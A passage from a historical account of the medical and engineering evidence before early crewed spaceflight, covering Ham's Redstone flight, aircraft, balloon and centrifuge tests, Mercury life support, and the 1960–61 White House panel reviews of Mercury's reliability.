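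Ham pressed the left lever in time on all nine occasions. Henry and Mosely give an average reaction time of 0.82 seconds, against 0.80 before the flight. Their counts of right-lever presses for each 20 seconds of the flight add up to about 850. *Tests Versus Time* gives a figure of about 50, which cannot be right, because 50 presses in sixteen and a half minutes would be 20 seconds apart on average, and Ham would have received many more shocks than the two he did. The first shock seems to have come from a timing fault, because he had been pressing often enough to avoid it.

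Ham pressed the right lever about 27 times every 20 seconds during the first two minutes. He pressed it only seven times in the 20 seconds that included the 17 g peak, but recovered almost at once and averaged 25 while he was weightless. Re-entry then cut his rate to about eight, and it stayed there until he landed.

Ham's performance while weightless is reassuring. He could see the light, reach the levers and time his responses for more than six minutes, immediately after much greater acceleration than an astronaut should experience. However, a strong habit can survive considerable discomfort, and pressing a lever to avoid a shock takes less judgement than flying a capsule.

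Ham's poor performance after re-entry is harder to interpret. Henry and Mosely suggested that the capsule's swinging before the first parachute opened might have been responsible, but Ham was still pressing slowly several minutes later, under the main parachute. The psychologists who analysed the task pointed out that launch, weightlessness and re-entry could have contributed, alone or in combination. They concluded that his reaction time was unaffected. There is some room for doubt, because his five times before re-entry averaged about 0.72 seconds and the four afterwards about 0.91, though four readings are too few to establish that he had slowed.

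The researchers ruled out one explanation, tiredness. Ham had slept for only five hours and then spent nearly nine hours in restraint before launch. Two weeks later they put him through the same night and the same preparations on the ground, and he performed normally.

### Ham's condition afterwards

Four days before the flight, Ham's pulse ranged from 100 to 154 beats a minute. It averaged 158 early in the weightless period, returned to its prelaunch level after about four minutes of weightlessness, and reached 173 after re-entry. His temperature hardly changed. Jennings and Charles write that doctors also recorded low blood pressure on this flight with an invasive device, but Henry and Mosely list only heart traces, breathing and temperature among Ham's in-flight measurements. They say blood-pressure equipment was added for Enos, the chimpanzee who orbited in November 1961.

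On landing, the heat shield punched two holes in the capsule, which tipped over and took on about 800 pounds of seawater, some of it through the valve that had opened during launch. A helicopter picked up the capsule more than two and a half hours after landing. On the ship, Ham was alert and coordinated, and he accepted an apple and half an orange.

He was also tired and dehydrated, and when his doctors next weighed him he had lost about 5 per cent of his body weight. Neutrophils had risen from 31 to 94 per cent of his white blood cells. The laboratory had seen a milder form of this shift in chimpanzees after long sessions in heat and humidity. His blood also contained much higher levels of stress hormones. The day had been hard on him, but it is impossible to tell from these changes which part of it caused them, because the blood sample was taken after sixteen hours without food or water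 and a long wait in a sinking capsule. His blood count was normal again within about a week.

### The extra Redstone test

The Space Task Group took Ham's survival as a sign that the capsule was ready for a man. Wernher von Braun's team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the rocket, disagreed. It had seen the Redstone accelerate too much on two flights in a row. Kurt Debus, who ran the team's launches, wrote on 6 February that there must be at least one more uncrewed flight, with a "flawless performance" or at least no major shortcoming. According to *Tests Versus Time*, the Marshall engineers doubted that either fault would have endangered a passenger, but they held to the rule that nobody would fly until every responsible party was satisfied.

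NASA agreed and postponed Shepard's flight to late April. Marshall made seven changes to the rocket, including some to the thrust regulator, and flew it on 24 March with a dummy capsule that stayed attached. The rocket landed 307 miles away, five miles short of the target, and its speed was within 89 feet per second of the planned speed.

Because of the test, the United States lost its chance to put the first person in space, since Gagarin flew nineteen days later. Doctors learned nothing new about the body from the test, but it removed a specific danger that Ham's flight had exposed. In this respect the animal programme had worked as intended. Ham's flight revealed faults in the rocket, the air valve and the landing gear while there was still time to fix them, and none of those findings depended on how closely a chimpanzee resembles a man.

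### From chimpanzee to astronaut

Medical findings from animal flights depend on how closely the animal's responses resemble a human's. To learn what Ham's pulse of 173 implies for an astronaut, doctors could put a chimpanzee and a man through the flight's g forces on a centrifuge. If the chimpanzee's pulse reached about 170 there and the man's reached 130, then the real flight had added little to the chimpanzee's response, and doctors could reasonably expect a pulse of around 130 from the man in flight. Without the centrifuge readings, they couldn't tell whether 173 was normal or alarming.

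Ham and other chimpanzees had ridden a centrifuge to simulate a normal Redstone launch, but only to 6 g. Nobody had tested a chimpanzee on the ground at the 17 g and 14.7 g of Ham's actual flight, so there were no matching readings to compare with those from the flight. In April 1961 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee under the chemist Donald Hornig named this lack of data as one reason for its unease about Mercury. Its report, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, a NASA collection of documents, also complained that no one had measured how much strain the astronauts' own tests put on their bodies, which left little human data for comparison. The Mercury team assumed that a man who got through a test could cope with the same stress in flight.

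Some animal results were worrying, and the panel had no better way of applying those to people. Experimenters had found epileptic activity in the brains of monkeys at 5 g, a load that astronauts would certainly exceed, and no studies of men were comparably detailed. One of the early monkeys had vomited in flight. By April, nobody had explained the blood on Ham's harness. Henry and Mosely later reported a teaspoonful or two of dried vomit in his couch, possibly with traces of blood. They ruled out serious internal bleeding and blamed the waves.

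The gap between animals and humans was narrower for some questions than for others. Simple reaction times were known to be about 0.7 seconds for a chimpanzee and 0.5 for a man, according to *Tests Versus Time*. Heartbeat, breathing and swallowing are similar enough across mammals that the day two healthy dogs spent in orbit was strong evidence that weightlessness would not quickly stop any of these functions in humans. A dog is a poorer guide to whether an astronaut will faint when he stands up after a flight, because it stands on four legs and its heart does not have to pump blood as far upward.

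The Hornig panel wanted enough measurements on men and primates under combined stresses before the first crewed Mercury flight to estimate how much reserve an astronaut would have. A rumour exaggerated this into a demand for at least fifty more chimpanzee flights. NASA flew no more primates before Shepard's flight, but it planned to send one chimpanzee into orbit before the first astronaut. The panel welcomed this plan but warned that a single extra flight could provide only "minimum data".

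## Evidence from aircraft, balloons and ground tests

By May 1961 Americans had experienced most of the stresses of spaceflight without going to space. Pilots had been weightless in aircraft, balloonists had spent whole days above almost all of the atmosphere, and volunteers had undergone higher acceleration in a centrifuge than a normal Mercury flight would impose. But each test reproduced only one or two stresses, and most aircraft could produce weightlessness for only seconds at a time.

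### Floating for a minute

An aircraft makes its passengers weightless by following the path of a thrown ball. The pilot dives to gain speed, pulls up into a steep climb, and then pushes the stick forward until the wings produce no lift, using just enough engine power to cancel drag. Gravity alone then determines the aircraft's path, so the aircraft and the people in it are in free fall, on the way up as well as on the way down, until the pilot pulls out of the dive.

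The free fall lasts 2*v*/*g* seconds, where *v* is the aircraft's upward speed at the start and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. The C-131, a propeller-driven transport, gave 10 to 15 seconds. A 15-second free fall requires an upward speed of about 74 metres per second (165 miles per hour) and a climb of 276 metres. The F-100F, a supersonic two-seat fighter, gave about 60 seconds, which requires four times that speed and a climb of 4.4 kilometres. Doubling the time requires four times the height, so an ordinary jet could not go much beyond a minute.

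In 1950, Fritz and Heinz Haber, brothers who worked for the Air Force School of Aviation Medicine in Texas, proposed flying aircraft along parabolic arcs to produce brief weightlessness. According to *Exploring the Human Factor*, the test pilots Scott Crossfield and Charles Yeager tried it the following year, for up to 20 seconds at a time. Crossfield reported "befuddlement" at first but no serious loss of coordination. Yeager felt that he was falling, and on one flight he felt that he was spinning and "lost in space".

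Air Force researchers later flew the manoeuvre thousands of times. They asked people to hit a target with a metal stylus or mark crosses in a pattern, and most missed at first but improved with practice. Their subjects ate from tubes, drank from squeeze bottles and urinated without much difficulty. Some felt sick or disoriented, but most found weightlessness pleasant once they adjusted. The Air Force doctor David Simons concluded in 1955 that weightlessness caused no abnormality in heart rate or blood pressure.

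These results showed that a weightless man could swallow and aim his hand. They are weaker evidence about nausea, because the aircraft pressed its passengers into their seats before and after each arc, and these rapid changes could have caused the nausea as easily as weightlessness. The flights also did not test prolonged weightlessness. By April 1958 Herbert Stallings, an Air Force doctor, had flown more than 4,000 arcs and estimated his total weightless time at about 37 hours, roughly twenty times the length of Gagarin's flight. But his weight returned after every arc, and each period of weightlessness averaged only about 33 seconds.

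The astronauts flew in both aircraft. They ate, drank and practised mechanical tasks while strapped into the back seat of the F-100F, and noticed little or no difference from ordinary flying. In the C-131 they floated free, turned flips and walked on the ceiling. John Glenn wrote to a fellow test pilot in December 1959 that he had "finally found the element in which I belong". Robert Voas, who ran the astronauts' training, found their lack of unusual sensations in the F-100F encouraging for Mercury, since a Mercury astronaut would also be strapped in. The F-100F flights were less relevant to Apollo, whose crew would move around a cabin for up to two weeks, and the astronauts had tried free movement for only about 15 seconds at a time.

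### The X-15

The X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a B-52 bomber, took pilots higher and faster than any other aircraft. As of May 1961, Joseph Walker held its altitude and speed records. He had reached 169,600 feet (52 kilometres) on 30 March and 3,307 miles per hour on 25 May, the day of Kennedy's speech. Freedom 7 had flown more than three and a half times as high and more than one and a half times as fast.

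At full performance, the X-15 was supposed to give about five minutes of weightlessness, but Walker's March flight gave much less. Coasting from 120,000 feet up to his peak altitude and back takes just under two minutes, and the thin air there still causes slight drag.

The X-15 was more useful as evidence about a pilot's skill. Four of its pilots, including Neil Armstrong, described a typical flight in NASA's *Proceedings of the Second National Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Space* (1962). The pilot steered with the tail surfaces during the climb. Once the engine had shut down and the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to work, he held the aircraft's attitude with small hydrogen peroxide rockets like Mercury's. He then re-entered and glided to a landing, consistently within 1,500 feet of a mark on a dry lake bed. Within about ten minutes he went through rocket thrust, near-weightlessness,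 re-entry and a landing that he could not attempt twice. Apart from spaceflight itself, this was the best evidence that a test pilot could keep his skill through several real stresses in a row.

Over the X-15 programme, which ran until 1968, pilots' heart rates in flight were commonly 145 to 160 beats a minute and sometimes reached about 185. Shepard's had peaked at 138. The X-15 pilots flew accurately at these rates, so a fast pulse in a test pilot did not mean that he was about to fail.

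### Balloons near the edge of space

At 100,000 feet, a balloonist has about 99 per cent of the atmosphere below him and would die almost at once without a sealed cabin or a pressure suit. Three American projects sent people to or near this height for much longer than any rocket flight lasted.

| Flight | Date | Crew | Greatest height | Duration | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhigh I | June 1957 | Joseph Kittinger | 96,000 ft | Nearly 7 hours | Sealed capsule |
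| Manhigh II | August 1957 | David Simons | About 101,000 ft | 32 hours | Sealed capsule |
| Strato-Lab | June 1958 | Malcolm Ross, M. L. Lewis | About 80,000 ft | Almost 35 hours | Sealed cabin |
| Manhigh III | October 1958 | Clifton McClure | Nearly 100,000 ft | Cut short of a planned 24 hours | Sealed capsule |
| Excelsior III | August 1960 | Joseph Kittinger | 102,800 ft | About 2 hours | Pressure suit |
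| Strato-Lab High 5 | 4 May 1961 | Malcolm Ross, Victor Prather | 113,740 ft | More than 8 hours | Pressure suits |

Simons had spent years sending animals up in sealed capsules, and he designed Manhigh's life support using a mouse's oxygen needs as his unit. A guinea pig needed as much oxygen as eight mice, and a man as much as 300. The animal capsules could support 100 mice, so Simons's team at least tripled the capacity of each system and made the capsule big enough for a man. The method was crude, but the system kept Simons alive for 32 hours.

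Simons's concentration failed before the equipment did. During the first afternoon he spent 15 per cent of his time dictating observations nobody had asked for. The next morning the ground crew could not get three coherent position readings in a row from him. That afternoon, after 40 hours on duty, he dictated nothing, even when his telescope focused the sun on his pressure suit and the suit began to smoulder. Simons blamed tiredness and heat. In ground tests, other men in pressure suits had become irritable and stopped answering the intercom once the capsule reached about 78 °F (26 °C).

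Simons's team redesigned the cooling for Manhigh III, but the new system failed and the capsule reached 95 °F (35 °C). Doctors on the ground were receiving McClure's pulse and breathing by radio, and concluded from these readings that he could bring the balloon down normally, which spared him an emergency parachute descent into mountains. He landed with a body temperature of at least 106.5 °F (41.4 °C), which is high enough to kill. Freedom 7's cabin grew about as hot as McClure's capsule, but Shepard had a ventilated suit.

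Project Excelsior tested whether a man could bail out from the stratosphere in a pressure suit. On Kittinger's first jump, from 76,000 feet in November 1959, the small parachute meant to steady him did not open properly. At about 30,000 feet he began spinning at up to 87 revolutions a minute and passed out, and his reserve parachute opened automatically at 10,000 feet. Researchers had expected a man to stay conscious at considerably faster spins. The second jump went well. During the ascent for the third, his right glove failed to pressurise and his hand swelled until he could not use it, though it recovered after he landed.

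Ross and Prather flew the day before Shepard, in an open balloon gondola and in Navy pressure suits of the type that Mercury used. The suits protected them at about half a per cent of normal air pressure. After the balloon came down in the Gulf of Mexico, Prather slipped from the recovery helicopter's sling, his suit filled with water, and he drowned. Mercury astronauts were also going to land in the sea and be picked up by helicopter.

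Kittinger later pointed out that he, Ross and Prather had been fairly passive in their suits. They had made observations and worked switches, which is much less than an astronaut would have to do outside a spacecraft. He also said that no balloon could test weightlessness, radiation or the full problem of temperature control in space. A balloon holds its passengers up, so at 113,000 feet they weigh almost as much as they do on the ground.

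### Up to 16 g at Johnsville

A spinning centrifuge's seat pushes the rider inwards to keep him moving in a circle, and he feels this push as extra weight. The Navy's centrifuge at Johnsville, Pennsylvania, had a 50-foot arm, and its rider reached 16 g at about 110 miles per hour, or one turn every two seconds.

The g-force a person can tolerate depends mainly on its direction. If it acts from head to feet, blood drains from the brain and he blacks out. If he lies on his back, with the force acting from chest to back, he can tolerate much more because his heart and brain are at nearly the same level, although breathing becomes hard. In 1952 an Air Force team under E. R. Ballinger exposed men in this position to loads that built up to 10 g. They had chest pain and shortness of breath, and some lost consciousness. Ballinger set the safe limit for a space passenger at 8 g.

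A better couch and posture raised that figure. In July 1958 the engineer Maxime Faget and his colleagues brought to Johnsville a fibreglass couch moulded to fit a test pilot. Carter Collins, a smaller man, lay in it with foam rubber filling the gaps and withstood 20.7 g for six seconds. Because the couch did not fit Collins closely, the result suggested that the angle of the body mattered more than the exact shape of the couch, although NASA still gave each astronaut a couch moulded to his own body.

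The astronauts trained at Johnsville in August 1959, April 1960 and October 1960. Glenn wrote that they had reached 16 g, and that staying conscious took almost all the strength and technique they had. They learned to strain their muscles against the load, and their tolerance rose considerably with practice. On other runs the force reversed direction within two seconds, from 9 g pressing them into the couch to 9 g throwing them against the straps. Glenn had doubted that anyone could bear this but found it "quite tolerable".

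The 16 g runs were a sensible precaution, because Ham's escape rocket had briefly subjected him to 17 g. They also gave NASA good reason to expect Shepard to cope with the 11 or 12 g of a normal suborbital re-entry. Ground tests left less doubt about acceleration than about any other stress.

### Spinning, steering and rehearsing faults

NASA used several machines to find out whether an astronaut could control a capsule, and to teach him how. The most violent was the Multi-Axis Spin Test Inertia Facility in Cleveland, three nested frames that could spin a man about three axes at once, at up to 30 revolutions a minute. He had to stop the spinning with a Mercury hand controller while watching Mercury dials. On a gentler trainer at Langley, the astronaut's couch floated on a cushion of air, and he lined himself up with a picture of the Earth seen through an imitation periscope.

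Shepard flew most of his 120 simulated missions in stationary trainers. The main one reproduced the inside of the capsule, with a computer driving the instruments. From September 1960 NASA linked it to the Mercury Control Center for full rehearsals. Christopher Kraft, who was in charge of the flight plan, told NASA's June 1961 conference that the astronauts and controllers had done about 40 of these before Shepard's flight, many with simulated breakdowns. The training staff kept a card for each fault that the manufacturer's engineers thought possible, and wrote on the back when an astronaut had faced it and what he had done.

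### A week in a cabin, weeks in bed

Apollo's planners wanted flights of 14 days, so they needed to know about effects that develop slowly. Air Force researchers in San Antonio had built a sealed cabin with about 100 cubic feet of living space, and in February 1958 Donald Farrell, an airman, spent seven days alone in it. His physical condition caused no alarm, but the psychologist George Hauty reported that Farrell's daily log went from good spirits to "the seemingly abrupt onset of frank hostility", and that his performance at his tasks deteriorated severely. Farrell was only one subject, and an Apollo astronaut would have two companions, who might make such a week easier or harder.

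Doctors could not make anyone weightless for a week, but they could take much of the load off a person's muscles, bones and circulation by putting him to bed or floating him in water. In the 1940s John Deitrick, Donald Whedon and Ephraim Shorr, physicians in New York, put four healthy young men in plaster casts from the waist down and kept them in bed for six to seven weeks. The men lost calcium from their bones and protein from their muscles. They also fainted more easily when a table tilted them upright. Doctors call faintness or falling blood pressure on standing up orthostatic intolerance.

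Immersion in water seemed to act faster. Duane Graveline, an Air Force doctor, spent seven days in a tank, and the results appeared in May 1961. He came out weaker, and his circulation worked poorly when he was upright. At the Navy's medical school in Pensacola, Ashton Graybiel and a colleague immersed three men for ten hours a day over two weeks, and the men also tolerated the tilt table less well afterwards.

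The trials on these eight men provided the best evidence available in 1961 that a long flight would weaken an astronaut. They were a better guide than the flight of the dogs Belka and Strelka, which lasted one day instead of seven or more. But the trials did not fully reproduce weightlessness. A man in bed still has his weight pressing on his back. In water, pressure pushes blood from his legs into his chest, and gravity still acts on the balance organs in his inner ear. The casts also stopped the men from exercising, which an astronaut could do in a large enough cabin. Doctors therefore had grounds for expecting faintness and bone loss after a long flight, but could not reliably predict how severe they would be or how soon they would begin.

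### How Mercury kept an astronaut alive

Mercury's designers chose to fill the cabin with pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure. Air at sea level exerts 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi), but only about 3.1 psi of this comes from oxygen, so pure oxygen at 5 to 5.5 psi gives the lungs more than enough. This arrangement also needs only one gas and puts less strain on the cabin walls.

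The first plan was to keep some nitrogen in the cabin, partly to reduce the risk of fire, while the suit ran on pure oxygen. Link explains that ground tests ended that plan because nitrogen could collect in the suit. The suit's regulator added oxygen only when the pressure dropped, so nitrogen could hold the pressure up while the astronaut used up the oxygen. NASA therefore filled the cabin with pure oxygen as well, and tried to control the fire risk by choosing materials carefully.

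The astronaut wore his pressure suit throughout the flight, and the suit and the cabin had separate circuits. Samonski (1967), in *Technical History of the Environmental Control System for Project Mercury*, traced the path of the gas around the suit circuit:

1. Cool oxygen entered the suit at the waist, and tubes led it to the hands and feet. It flowed back over the body, picking up heat and moisture, collected exhaled carbon dioxide in the helmet and left through a hose.
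2. A steel screen caught solid particles. A fan then drove the gas onwards at 11.4 cubic feet a minute, and a spare fan started automatically if the first one failed.
3. The gas passed through a canister, in which a pound of activated charcoal removed smells and 4.6 pounds of lithium hydroxide removed the carbon dioxide. The reaction is 2 LiOH + CO<sub>2</sub> → Li<sub>2</sub>CO<sub>3</sub> + H<sub>2</sub>O, and it gives off heat.
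4. A heat exchanger cooled the gas to about 45 °F (7 °C). On the other side of its metal plates, water evaporated into the vacuum of space and carried the heat away, much as sweat cools skin. The astronaut set the flow of water with a valve, and the suit circuit needed about 0.7 pounds an hour.
5. Moisture from his breath and sweat condensed in the cold gas, and a sponge soaked it up. Every half hour a piston squeezed the sponge out into a tank.
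6. The gas returned to the suit, and the regulator replaced the oxygen that the astronaut had used.

The cabin had its own heat exchanger. When cabin pressure fell to about 5.1 psi, a valve released more oxygen, which went through the suit first so that the astronaut always got the fresh supply. If a serious leak lowered cabin pressure to about 4 psi, the valve closed to stop wasting oxygen, and suit pressure stayed at 4.6 psi.

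Each of the two 28-hour oxygen tanks held four pounds. The first fed the pipes at 100 psi and the second at 80, so the second took over automatically when the first ran low and the pressure in the pipes dropped. The canister also had a margin. In theory, its 4.6 pounds of lithium hydroxide could absorb the carbon dioxide an astronaut was expected to breathe out, about 400 cubic centimetres a minute, for roughly 40 hours, though in practice some of the chemical would go unused.

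### What the chamber tests covered

AiResearch, which built the system, ran it with people in the cabin in December 1959. The astronauts had begun testing their suits in a Navy altitude chamber that autumn. They spent an hour in 5 psi of oxygen with the suit unpressurised, and another with the chamber at 1 psi and the suit at 4.75 psi. They then went through the heat and pressure changes of a simulated re-entry. The worst problem was the fit. Glenn's suit still did not fit after two rounds of tailoring, and Gordon Cooper's stretched.

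At the Naval Medical Research Institute in Maryland, doctors measured the astronauts' sweating and blood flow at 95 °F and 114 °F (35 °C and 46 °C). They also kept the men in a sealed chamber for three hours while carbon dioxide slowly built up, as it would if the canister failed. Voas recorded no ill effects in any of them. This was reassuring, but it raises a doubt about the plan to have an astronaut detect a build-up from his own symptoms, because the men cannot have learned those symptoms in the chamber if they felt none there.

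In October 1960 engineers mounted the suit circuit on the Johnsville centrifuge and ran it under manual and emergency conditions. Link writes that by then it was clear the system would support an astronaut in orbit. The tests support this for the chemistry, the pressures and the effects of high g, but were less informative about how the system would handle water. Because liquids do not flow downward in orbit, it had a sponge to collect moisture and a flexible bladder to push cooling water out of its tank. No chamber could test whether these parts would work for a whole day without gravity. In April 1961 the Hornig panel rated the system's reliability.

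### Longer spells and combined stresses

Apart from the X-15, no machine that stayed in the atmosphere could keep a person weightless for much more than a minute. Stallings's 4,000 arcs therefore could not have revealed an effect that took ten minutes or two days to appear. Bed rest and immersion lasted long enough but reproduced only some of the effects of weightlessness. Neither kind of test covered the first hours and days of a flight, when an astronaut's balance, appetite and sleep would have to adjust. Only Gagarin had direct experience of even the first hour.

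The Air Force doctors who examined the astronaut candidates in 1959 believed that an ideal test programme would apply all the stresses of a flight together, in the right order and strength. They could not do this because the heat chamber, the centrifuge and the other equipment were in different places.

Doctors had already found small areas of collapsed lung in men breathing pure oxygen under high g, an effect that tests of oxygen alone and of g alone would not have revealed. The nitrogen in ordinary air helps keep the lungs' tiny air sacs open because the blood absorbs it slowly. Pure oxygen passes quickly into the blood, and high g squeezes the emptied sacs shut. White and Laughlin report that regular deep breaths and an occasional cough were enough to prevent or reverse the collapse.

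Weightlessness followed by high g worried doctors more, since every returning astronaut would go through it. Harald von Beckh, an Air Force physician in New Mexico, tested this sequence by having pilots fly a weightless arc and then a steep downward spiral. He concluded that the half-minute or so of weightlessness had lowered his subjects' tolerance of g and slowed their recovery, and he urged designers to keep re-entry loads as low as possible. Shepard's flight, with 11.6 g after a few minutes of weightlessness, suggested that the effect was manageable for a fit man in a good couch. Von Beckh's method could not show whether the effect grew worse after a day or a week of weightlessness.

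The October 1960 centrifuge runs at Johnsville were the most complete rehearsal possible on the ground. The astronauts wore their own suits, lay in their own couches, breathed from the Mercury system and went through the g forces of a Redstone launch and re-entry. Doctors took blood and urine samples before and after. But the centrifuge could not reproduce the weightlessness between launch and re-entry, because a man on it always felt at least his normal weight.

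## Expert judgement before the decision

In the six months before Kennedy's speech, scientists advising the White House reviewed human spaceflight three times. A panel in December 1960 expected a lunar landing in about 1975. In January 1961 a committee of Kennedy's transition advisers warned him against endorsing Project Mercury as it stood, and in April another panel judged whether Mercury was ready to carry a man. The three reviews were not independent, because Donald Hornig chaired both panels and sat on the January committee. That committee's chairman, Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then became Kennedy's science adviser.

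### A landing "about 1975"

In May 1960, President Eisenhower first learned of NASA's plans for a lunar landing from a budget request, and he asked his science adviser to study the agency's goals and their cost. Hornig and five colleagues answered in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960). They expected Mercury to cost about $350 million and a flight around the Moon about $8 billion. A landing, they wrote, would cost another $26 billion to $38 billion and could be achieved only "about 1975".

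The panel estimated its costs and its date by comparing Nova, the proposed rocket for flying straight to the Moon, with Saturn, the largest rocket NASA was developing. It assumed that the cost of a space programme rises in proportion to the empty weight of its rocket. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, so the panel multiplied Saturn's costs by four for a low estimate and by six for a high one. It also assumed that Nova would trail Saturn by seven years. NASA hoped to put people on the larger version of Saturn in 1968 or 1969, which put Nova's date at 1975 or 1976. This was a forecast based on NASA's existing pace, not the earliest date that engineering or medicine would allow. A president willing to pay for both rockets at once could shorten the gap between them.

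The panel paid little attention to human endurance. It listed only bigger rockets, guidance for a safe touchdown and more rockets for the trip home as things a landing still needed. It described life support and radiation shielding as serious problems only for journeys to Venus or Mars, which would last many months or years. It expected doctors to collect physiological and psychological data in an orbiting laboratory during the 1960s, so it seems to have thought that the effects of a lunar flight on the crew could be measured as the work progressed.

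The panel's doubts were about reliability. NASA planned sixteen launches of the larger Saturn before anyone rode on it, and the panel asked whether that was enough. Even after sixteen successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The panel called Mercury "somewhat marginal" because the Atlas could barely lift the capsule into orbit, which made it hard to provide both a good chance of success and adequate safety. It also found no purely scientific case for sending people into space. Eisenhower, who received the findings on 20 December, reportedly said he was not willing to "hock his jewels" to send people to the Moon.

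### The Wiesner report

Three weeks later the nine advisers on the Wiesner Committee gave Kennedy their *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961). They expected people to explore space eventually and wanted the United States to take a vigorous part. But they thought it very unlikely that an American would be first into orbit, and noted that no vehicle then in development could land a man on the Moon and bring him back.

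The Wiesner Committee's advice on Mercury was partly political. It warned that if Kennedy let the programme run unchanged for more than a few months, he would in effect endorse it and take the blame for its failures. An astronaut's death would cause "serious national embarrassment", and stranding a man in orbit would be worse. The committee asked for an urgent and impartial appraisal of the programme, including its margins of safety and proposed physiological tests, and told Kennedy to be ready to change it drastically or cancel it. Meanwhile, it said, the government should stop advertising Mercury as its main objective in space. The committee's technical complaint was about the Atlas rocket, and it named no particular medical danger.

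The committee described its own review as hasty. Jennings and Charles report that Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, later said Wiesner had no direct contact with the agency before filing the report. The haste shows in the section on rockets. The committee proposed studying the Titan missile as a substitute for the Atlas, an option the Space Task Group had already studied and rejected. The committee also seems not to have known that NASA and the Air Force had set up a group in December to find out why an Atlas carrying a Mercury capsule had failed the previous July. That group recommended a steel band to stiffen the top of the rocket, and an Atlas fitted with one flew successfully on 21 February.

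Wiesner's report was the first of several setbacks for the Space Task Group. Kennedy released most of it on 12 January. Four days later Eisenhower's budget message questioned whether human spaceflight should continue after Mercury, and NASA's managers soon saw a longer, confidential version of Wiesner's criticism. *Tests Versus Time* describes these days as "darker than ever" for the Mercury team. The Washington Post thought Kennedy had tacitly adopted the report by appointing Wiesner, while Aviation Week thought he had rejected its advice on Mercury. Kennedy let the programme continue, and Hornig's second panel carried out the appraisal.

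### Rating Mercury

Hornig's second panel started work in February 1961. Its ten members included the physician Paul Beeson and the neurophysiologist Robert Livingston, who had advised NASA on life sciences, as well as two prominent aircraft designers, Edward Heinemann and Harrison Storms. They spent five days visiting the capsule factory, Cape Canaveral and Langley. The panel's medical experts then spent two more days at Langley and a day in Washington, and also met representatives of the CIA, the Air Force and the Army.

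Some of the panel's early worries were about the press. In *Some Aspects of Project Mercury*, a memorandum of 9 March, Wiesner (1961) told Kennedy's national security adviser that the panel feared the "catastrophic effect" of television cameras on the men in the control room. It also wanted officials to keep reporters away from the astronaut after landing long enough for doctors to question him properly. Wiesner expected the suborbital flight to be "man's first venture into space" and thought many people would compare it to Columbus's voyage.

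The panel submitted its *Report of Ad Hoc Mercury Panel* on 12 April, the day Gagarin flew. It sorted sixteen parts of the Mercury system into three classes:

| Class | Reliability | Parts of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–100% | Capsule structure and re-entry behaviour; separation mechanism; escape tower and abort rockets; abort sensing; manual control; retrorockets; parachutes; voice radio; ground stations; recovery operation; pilot and pilot training |
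| 2 | 85–95% | Landing bag; environmental control system; automatic control system |
| 3 | 70–85% | Booster (Redstone or Atlas); telemetry |

The members had seen a good deal of test data, but they stressed that their ratings were subjective. They had little choice but to rely on judgement, because NASA's own reliability study gave the astronaut no role and used failure rates that did not account for repairs already made. The revised results would not arrive until about July. The panel also learned very little about the manufacturer's analysis of possible failures because of a misunderstanding over the order of the briefings.

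The panel had flight records for the boosters, which indicated a reliability of about 75 to 80 per cent. It put the chance of a successful suborbital flight at around 75 per cent and the pilot's chance of surviving at 90 to 95 per cent, somewhat below NASA's own estimates. The estimate for a successful flight is close to the reliability of the booster alone, so the panel must have expected the backup systems to cover most other failures. If every part had to work, eleven parts at 97.5 per cent reliability and three at 90 per cent would reduce the chance of success to 55 per cent, excluding the booster.

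Members who knew aircraft testing well compared the risk to that of flying a new high-performance aeroplane. The panel thought the public expected something much safer. People assumed that NASA would wait until it was certain of bringing a man back, but the panel wrote that human spaceflight "will inevitably involve a high degree of risk". Wernher von Braun, whose team supplied the Redstone, had made the same complaint to his publicity chief in February. He wanted press releases to admit that there was a risk, possibly no greater than the one test pilots took on the first flights of new jets.

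### What happens when a booster fails

An unreliable booster need not kill its passenger. On Mercury, sensors were supposed to detect a failing rocket and trigger the escape rocket, which would pull the capsule clear. Suppose the booster fails on 25 per cent of flights, and that the abort sensing and the escape rocket each work 95 per cent of the time. Both work on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of the occasions when the astronaut needs them. The chance of a fatal booster failure is then

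0.25 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 per cent. One booster in four fails, but only about one flight in forty kills the astronaut.

This calculation treats the three parts as independent, but the panel warned that they were not. One failure can make another more likely. For example, an exploding rocket might cut the wires that carry the abort signal. If the booster's failure reduced the reliability of the sensing and the escape rocket to 80 per cent each, the chance of a fatal failure would rise to 9 per cent. Engineers could measure such connections only by launching dozens of Redstones with Mercury capsules on top, which nobody was going to do. The panel's survival estimate implies a 5 to 10 per cent chance of death from all causes, so it left some room for connected failures and for dangers unrelated to the booster.

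The panel also looked for parts of the capsule that had no backup, since the briefings had not mentioned any, and soon found some. A single explosive bolt held on the package of three retrorockets. A stray electric current could fire the bolt early and leave an astronaut in orbit with no way down, and unexplained currents had already spoiled two test flights on the small Little Joe rocket. A false signal could also release both parachutes while the capsule was still high in the air. The panel asked NASA to list every such item and give it special tests and inspections.

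The panel put the abort sensing system in Class 1, but with a reservation. During the February Atlas flight, the rocket had rolled back and forth almost enough to trigger an abort. One proposed remedy was to change the trigger setting, but the panel objected that the setting should depend on when the pilot was in danger, not on how much a particular missile rolled.

A launch failure soon showed both the weakness of the boosters and the value of an escape system. On 25 April an Atlas failed to turn onto its course, and the range safety officer destroyed it about 40 seconds after launch. The escape rocket pulled the capsule away, and crews recovered it. The panel had suggested putting a chimpanzee on that flight, but NASA had installed a mechanical dummy.

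### Life support and fire

On 15 and 16 March the panel met the Space Task Group to review the environmental control system, which had to keep the astronaut alive in the small cabin. The panel liked the design. It found only one part that had no backup in automatic mode, the valve for emergency oxygen, and the astronaut could work that by hand. But as far as the panel knew, nobody had yet run full environmental and vibration tests on the complete unit in its final form. Without those tests, it would not place the system in Class 1.

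This caution is compatible with Link's more confident view of the October 1960 centrifuge tests. Those tests showed that the suit circuit worked, but the panel wanted to know how often a complete production unit would fail after being shaken by a rocket, and a few successful runs are not enough to estimate that.

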